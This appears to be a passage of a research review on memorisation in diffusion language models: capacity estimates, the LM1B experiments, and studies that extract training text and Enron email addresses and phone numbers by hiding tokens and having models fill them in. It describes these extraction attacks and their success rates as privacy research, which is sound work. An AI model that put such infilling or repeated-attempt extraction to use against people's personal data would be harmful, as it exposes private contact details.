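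Early in training, the savings on training strings and unseen strings grew together towards 14.5 bits. Later, the two larger models saved more than that on their training strings, while getting worse on unseen ones. All three models had started to generalise long before they could have reached their capacity by memorising.

Both results can be right, because Wang and colleagues followed models during training, whereas Morris and colleagues mainly compared models trained on different amounts of data. A model can learn general patterns first, then lose them as it memorises a small training set, so that by the end it appears only ever to have memorised. Favero also observed generalisation before memorisation in diffusion models. "Memorise until full, then generalise" is therefore a fair description of what happens as the dataset grows, but not of what happens during a training run.

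### A rough prediction for the LM1B models

Predicting a transition point from capacity also requires an estimate of how much information the corpus contains. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, who compiled LM1B, counted 829 million words, including sentence markers. Their best combination of models had a perplexity of 43.8, which is 5.45 bits per word. That gives about 4.5 billion bits for the whole corpus. Dividing each model's capacity by this number gives the share of the corpus it could store:

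| | Tiny | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 23.7 | 139.3 | 384.0 |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter (million bits) | 85 | 501 | 1,382 |
| Share of LM1B at 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.9% | 11% | 31% |
| Share at 2 bits | 1.0% | 6.2% | 17% |
| Share at 0.8 bits | 0.4% | 2.5% | 6.8% |

Pham and colleagues give no values for the observed transition points. Their examples show only that the transition point for Medium lies between 0.07% and 100% of the corpus. The prediction falls within this range, but almost any other would too. Measuring the transition points with the released models would test the prediction properly.

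Even if capacity is the limit, the observed points could differ from the table for several reasons. The estimate of 4.5 billion bits assumes that the model predicts English well, but knowledge of English also uses capacity. One of the models Chelba and colleagues tested had about 30 million parameters, not many more than Tiny, and a perplexity of 243. At that perplexity, the corpus would take up 6.6 billion bits, and the share of it that Tiny could store would fall from 1.9% to 1.3%.

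In the recovery test, by contrast, about three quarters of the tokens are still in place at t = 0.25, so the model needs to store only enough information to fill in the rest. It could therefore restore its training text perfectly even if the dataset were too large for it to store every sentence in full.

Medium's training may also end before the model reaches its capacity. At 31% of the corpus, it would train on each sequence between 55 and 240 times, depending on how Pham and colleagues divided the text. Morris and colleagues' models trained on each string about 256 times in the run with 8 million strings, and used only a little over half of their capacity. Strings and sentences aren't directly comparable, but Medium's transition probably begins well before 31%.

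### Why diffusion training may give a different figure

An autoregressive model always predicts a given word of a training sentence from the same preceding words. A diffusion model must restore the sentence from many differently corrupted versions, which may take more parameters per sentence. Under uniform noise, it must also learn to identify which words are corrupted. Both demands would lower the number of bits it can store per parameter.

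Training for a fixed number of steps and using dropout may also have kept the LM1B models from filling their capacity. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models leaked much less personal information than autoregressive ones in matched tests. This is consistent with diffusion models having a lower capacity, but it could have other causes.

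Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other architectures or training set-ups. Training uniform diffusion models on the same random strings would test this directly. With 2,048 equally likely tokens, guessing restores only 0.05% of the corrupted ones, so nearly all recovery would come from memory.

### Which passages a model keeps

A model need not divide its capacity evenly across its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. Spread evenly, that would be far too little to reproduce any of the text. But if each token takes 4 bits to store, the same capacity could hold 7 billion tokens in full, which is a tiny fraction of the training text but equivalent to tens of thousands of novels.

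Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that a model is more likely to recite a passage when the model is larger, the training data contains more copies of the passage, or the prompt is longer. All three effects are log-linear, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount of recited text. They also found that the pattern becomes more complicated across different families of models.

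It is hard to establish what causes memorisation by studying existing models, because a passage that appears thousands of times online may also be unusually easy to predict, as a standard legal notice is. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how often to repeat each text. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

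Memorisation increased with the number of copies, and the larger model needed fewer copies. For a given number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. This is somewhat surprising, because both were trained on each inserted copy once. Favero's results on training time would not predict the difference either, because a corpus five times as large should make copying take five times as long, but a single pass through it also provides five times as much training.

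Forgetting is a likely explanation, since the copies are further apart in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues tested this by inserting the texts during only part of training. The final model hadn't memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter, but it had memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout.

The amount of context in the prompt also had a large effect. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough to infer missing personal details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. The recovery test for diffusion models is closer to prompting with most of the biography.

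Estimates of how many copies a model needs to memorise a text depend on how memorisation is measured. For Wikipedia passages, four copies clearly lowered the larger model's loss, but verbatim recitation increased only at 16. Wei and colleagues could also retrieve personal details from other models trained on differently worded versions of the same biographies, so removing exact duplicates from training data would not prevent this kind of memorisation.

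Models can also memorise text that appears only once in the training data. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more text than it could hold, with no duplicates, and it still memorised a few passages, which tended to contain rare words. Of the 20 it had memorised most strongly, 17 included text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one entire Japanese passage from a single token. Such passages share little with the rest of the training data, so general patterns do little to help predict them.

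Repetition was nearly constant in the LM1B experiment because Chelba and colleagues removed duplicate sentences when they compiled the corpus, which reduced it from about 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion. The drop in recovery of training text to the level of held-out text was therefore measured on sentences that each appeared once in the corpus. One could look for exceptions by inserting randomly chosen sentences into the full corpus 4, 16 or 64 times and measuring the recovery of each group separately. If diffusion models resemble autoregressive ones here, dataset size will determine how well a model restores the average sentence, and repetition will largely determine which sentences it still restores perfectly.

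## Recovery of training text from large diffusion language models

The largest model in the LM1B experiment has 384 million parameters, but some public diffusion language models have 7 billion or more. In 2026, two groups tested models of this size by hiding part of a training text and having the model fill it in. They wanted to measure extraction, which means getting a model to output training text that was not in its input, so they focused on exact copies and personal details rather than average token recovery.

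Both groups used masked diffusion models, whereas the LM1B models use uniform diffusion.

### Extraction with any pattern of hidden tokens

Extraction tests on autoregressive models usually supply the beginning of a passage. Luo and colleagues extend the definition to any pattern of hidden tokens. They build on a measure that Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, which allows for repeated attempts. A text is extractable if the probability that at least one of n attempts restores every hidden token is p or more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this requires

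n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If q is 0.001, for example, a 50% chance of success takes 693 attempts and a 99% chance takes 4,603. Luo and colleagues allow 10,000 attempts, so a text can count as extractable at p = 50% even if only about one attempt in 14,400 succeeds.

### Why more denoising steps make exact copies likelier

A masked diffusion model can fill in all the hidden tokens in one step or over several steps. Suppose a training text reads "she moved to New York in 1998", the city is hidden, and the model gives New York and Los Angeles equal probability. In a single step, it chooses the two words independently, so it produces "New York" 25% of the time and "New Angeles" equally often. If it fills in one word first, it can choose the other to match, so it recovers the original text 50% of the time.

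Luo and colleagues prove that when a model fills in tokens in a fixed order, splitting a step into smaller ones can't make an exact copy less likely. They assume that making more of the correct tokens visible never lowers the probability of recovering the rest.

The assumption is reasonable for memorised text, where each extra token helps identify the passage, but it doesn't hold for all text. If a recipe says "add the salt and sugar", revealing "salt" makes "pepper" more likely and "sugar" less likely.

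Luo and colleagues also describe autoregressive generation as the limiting case, with one token per step in a fixed order. This comparison concerns only how the text is generated, so we can't use it to determine which of two differently trained models has memorised more.

They tested the effect of extra steps on a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters. They used 200 patterns of hidden tokens, choosing only those the model had an estimated chance of more than 1% of restoring in one step. Over 10,000 attempts per pattern at each setting, the typical success rate rose with the number of steps. But this selection favours text that is easy to fill in. In one example, a passage about climate change, many of the hidden tokens are words such as "the" and "as", or the second half of "greenhouse", which any good model could supply.

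In another test, they hid 20 of 100 tokens and counted the errors in each of the model's attempts to recover them. The counts roughly followed a bell curve, but extreme results were more common than on a true bell curve. An exact copy is usually an extreme result, so a model's average recovery rate is a poor guide to how often it copies a text exactly.

### Personal details from a prefix

Luo and colleagues trained three diffusion models and one autoregressive model on the same public text. They then trained these four models and LLaDA-8B, a public diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, for one pass each on the Enron emails, a public archive from a bankrupt energy company. Each model received the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and had to fill in the address or number. The diffusion models filled in one token per step. The table shows how many of 3,000 prompts of each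 kind had at least a 50% chance of producing the correct answer within 10,000 attempts.

| Model | Parameters | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 170 million | 2 | 0 |
| Diffusion | 629 million | 10 | 0 |
| Diffusion | 1.1 billion | 16 | 0 |
| Autoregressive | 1.1 billion | 213 | 5 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 8 billion | 179 | 23 |

Larger diffusion models leaked more than smaller ones. But the autoregressive model leaked 13 times as many email addresses as the diffusion model when both had 1.1 billion parameters. LLaDA-8B leaked about as many addresses as the much smaller autoregressive model, although it was originally trained on about 150 times as many tokens.

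Luo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from training. An autoregressive model learns to continue a text from its beginning, as this test requires, whereas a diffusion model learns to fill scattered gaps. If 50 tokens of a 100-token text are hidden at random, the chance that they are the last 50 is about 1 in 10²⁹. The diffusion loss also covers only the hidden tokens, which are about half of the text on average, so the model learns from fewer predictions in each pass.

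Luo and colleagues tested whether ordinary prediction, rather than memorisation, could explain the recovery by comparing Enron emails with spam messages that the models had not trained on. The models gave the correct hidden tokens a higher probability in the Enron emails. This is fairly weak evidence of memorisation, because spam differs from office email, and a model that had learned only Enron's general style would show the same difference. Enron emails that the models had not trained on would have been a better control.

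### Context on both sides of a gap

Wang and Asokan (2026) argue in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* that prefix tests underestimate the risk because a diffusion model can also use the text after a gap. They studied LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, another public diffusion model. The original training data are not public, so they fine-tuned each model for five epochs, or passes, on 10,000 sequences and tried to recover those sequences.

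One set of sequences came from the Pile, a large public text collection. Wang and Asokan took 5,000 passages of 100 tokens from it and showed the model 50 tokens of each, varying only which 50. These are the results for LLaDA-8B:

| Visible tokens | Passages restored exactly | Hidden tokens restored |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 5.1% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 5.3% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 8.3% |
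| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 8.1% |
| Random 50 | 0.37% | 56.2% |

LLaDA restored more than twice as many passages verbatim with context on both sides as with only a prefix, and Dream restored about three times as many. These numbers are small, however, since 0.41% is about 20 passages for LLaDA, and Dream went from about two passages to seven. Two-sided context also worked better when Wang and Asokan trained only a small adapter, and when they showed the model from 30 to 70 tokens.

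A diffusion model can also recover a prompt from its response. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of prompts and responses, then tested it on short pairs. It reproduced 10.3% of the responses exactly from the prompts and 3.4% of the prompts from the responses. Recovering prompts matters for privacy because a user's question may be more sensitive than the answer. But short texts are easier to guess, and Wang and Asokan report no control for this test.

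### Comparison with corrupted-token recovery

The last column of the table gives the token-wise extraction rate, which is calculated the same way as Pham and colleagues' corrupted-token recovery rate, but over hidden positions instead of corrupted ones. The random pattern is closest to their test at t = 0.5, but it is easier because the model is given the positions of the missing tokens and always outputs the most probable answer.

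The token-wise rate depends heavily on how the hidden tokens are arranged. Most scattered hidden tokens have a visible token next to them, while nearly all hidden tokens in a single block are surrounded by other hidden tokens. LLaDA restored about 5% of the hidden tokens in the first two patterns in the table, which have one border between visible and hidden text, and about 8% in the next two, which have two borders. Much of this increase may therefore come from ordinary prediction close to the visible text.

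With random gaps, LLaDA restored 56% of the hidden tokens but only 0.37% of the passages exactly. Wang and Asokan attribute the high token rate mainly to the visible words and use exact copies as their main measure of risk. That measure is sensible, but exact copies need a baseline too. For the Pile, they report no results on unseen passages or from the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of either rate comes from memorisation.

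The missing baseline, the recovery rate on text the model was not trained on, could matter a lot. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the autoregressive model OLMo 2 32B, when continuing Wikipedia passages, reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of those it had trained on and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had not. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore ordinary prediction.

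Cooper and colleagues propose a test that compares each training text with unseen texts of the same source, format and length. If there are N unseen texts, and the score is the probability that the model generates a text, then

p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts with at least the same score) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 unseen texts score at least as high as the training text, the p-value is 0.005. A low p-value is evidence of memorisation, but a high one doesn't rule it out. The same test could identify individual memorised sentences in a token recovery experiment, with the share of restored tokens as the score.

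Cooper and colleagues also show that memorised text may be impossible to extract in practice. For 50-token passages from books, they could detect memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B at generation probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷, which is too low for anyone to obtain the passage by repeated attempts.

### When only the personal details are hidden

Wang and Asokan reported controls for personal details. They fine-tuned the models on 10,000 Enron emails and measured recall, the share of hidden email addresses or phone numbers that appeared in the output. With 25 visible tokens on each side, LLaDA recovered 6.3% of the addresses, compared with 2.0% from a 50-token prefix. On unseen Enron emails with two-sided context, it recovered 0.1%, and before fine-tuning it recovered none. Ordinary prediction therefore explains very little of the 6.3% recall.

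Recall was much higher when only the personal details were hidden. This corresponds to a situation in which someone has a redacted copy of the training data, for example after a court-ordered release. Wang and Asokan compared the models before and after fine-tuning:

| Model and hidden detail | Tokens restored, before | Whole details restored, before | Tokens restored, after | Whole details restored, after |
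|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, email addresses | 14.2% | 1.4% | 52.9% | 40.5% |
| LLaDA, phone numbers | 38.5% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 28.9% |
| Dream, email addresses | 25.4% | 2.1% | 38.7% | 10.8% |
| Dream, phone numbers | 42.2% | 0.1% | 67.2% | 35.8% |

Before fine-tuning, LLaDA restored 38.5% of the tokens in phone numbers but almost no complete numbers. Hyphens and common area codes are probably easy to predict. The fairly high token rate therefore provides almost no evidence about memorisation.

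The rise in LLaDA's recall of addresses from 1.4% to 40.5% must come from fine-tuning, but some of it may not be due to memorisation. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also makes unseen text easier to reconstruct. Across six kinds of text, the reconstruction loss fell by 2.19 to 2.75 nats for training text and by 1.39 to 2.12 nats for unseen text. At least half of the improvement on training text would therefore have occurred even if the model had not memorised those examples.

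In the Enron test, a model could learn how the company formed email addresses from employees' names and then complete an address it had never seen. Wang and Asokan tested unseen emails only with larger gaps, so they can't rule this out for gaps that cover just the address. The results for phone numbers are more convincing, because a phone number can't be worked out from a name.

They also fine-tuned Meta's autoregressive LLaMA-2-7B on the same emails. When each model received only the text before the address, LLaMA-2 recovered 35.9% of the addresses, LLaDA 16.3% and Dream 2.9%, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' findings. When the diffusion models also received the text after the gap, they recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details, and LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the addresses, more than LLaMA-2 had.

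However, LLaDA had more information in that comparison. When Wang and Asokan used the later text to choose among several answers from LLaMA-2, LLaMA-2's recall rose by 14 percentage points to 49.9%, putting it ahead of LLaDA again. Diffusion models therefore leaked less than autoregressive ones in these tests, but a test that supplies only a prefix greatly underestimates how much diffusion models can leak.

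Further training doesn't reliably remove memorised contact details. After Wang and Asokan trained the Enron version of LLaDA on general instructions, it recovered fewer email addresses, but its recall of phone numbers hardly changed.

### An earlier test on images

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues had already used a fill-in test with a better control. They hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and compared models that had trained on a photograph with models that had not. For each photograph, they generated 5,000 completions and kept the ten that scored as most likely to be memorised on a separate measure. These were much closer to the original when the model had trained on the photograph. Because both groups of models completed the same photographs, the result can't be explained by some photographs being harder to complete than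 others.

The released LM1B models allow a similar comparison for text. The training sets are nested, so about 3% of the corpus is in the 100% set but not in the 97% set. Those sentences are training text for the full-corpus model but new to the 97% model, which is the same size. If both models restore them equally well on average, the full-corpus model has retained little that helps it repair those particular sentences.

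It would be best to make the comparison at several noise levels. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues found that moderate noise worked best for telling whether a photograph was in a model's training set. Almost any model can remove very light noise, and no model can recover the original from very heavy noise, so tests at either extreme reveal little about memorisation.

### The missing variable is the amount of training text

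The LM1B experiment varied the size of the training set, but neither Luo and colleagues nor Wang and Asokan did, so their results can't show where large diffusion models change from copying to generalising. Wang and Asokan also measured recovery only for fine-tuning data, so we can't use their rates to estimate how much of its original training text LLaDA would reproduce.

The fine-tuning sets were very small for LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. Even if each of the 10,000 sequences had 1,000 tokens, the set would contain about 50 million bits of information, less than 1% of the model's capacity at the low estimate of 0.8 bits per parameter. Yet the model restored fewer than 1% of the Pile passages exactly.

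LLaDA's low rate of exact copying is more likely due to short fine-tuning than to limited capacity. Its five passes took only about 1,560 steps, while the LM1B models trained for a million steps and saw each sentence at least 17 times. LLaDA would probably copy much more after longer fine-tuning, so a low rate of exact copying after five passes is poor evidence that a large diffusion model has moved beyond memorisation.

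Fine-tuning the same model on sets of 100 to 100,000 sequences would make these tests much more like the LM1B experiment. One series could keep the number of training steps fixed and another the number of passes over the data, to separate the effect of more text from the effect of less repetition.
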